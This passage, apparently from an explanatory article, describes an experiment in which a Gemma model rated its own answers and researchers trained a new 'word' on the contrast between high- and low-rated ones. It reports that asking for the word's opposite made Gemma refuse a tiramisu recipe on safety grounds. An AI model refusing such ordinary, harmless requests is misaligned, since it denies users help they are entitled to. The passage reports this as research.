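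The concept came from the model itself in only one small experiment. In their earlier paper arguing for new words, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap is small but probably not meaningless, because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. The first kind of request led to an effusive tiramisu recipe and the second to a refusal on safety grounds. The researchers could already see from the ratings that Gemma often rated refusals lowest.
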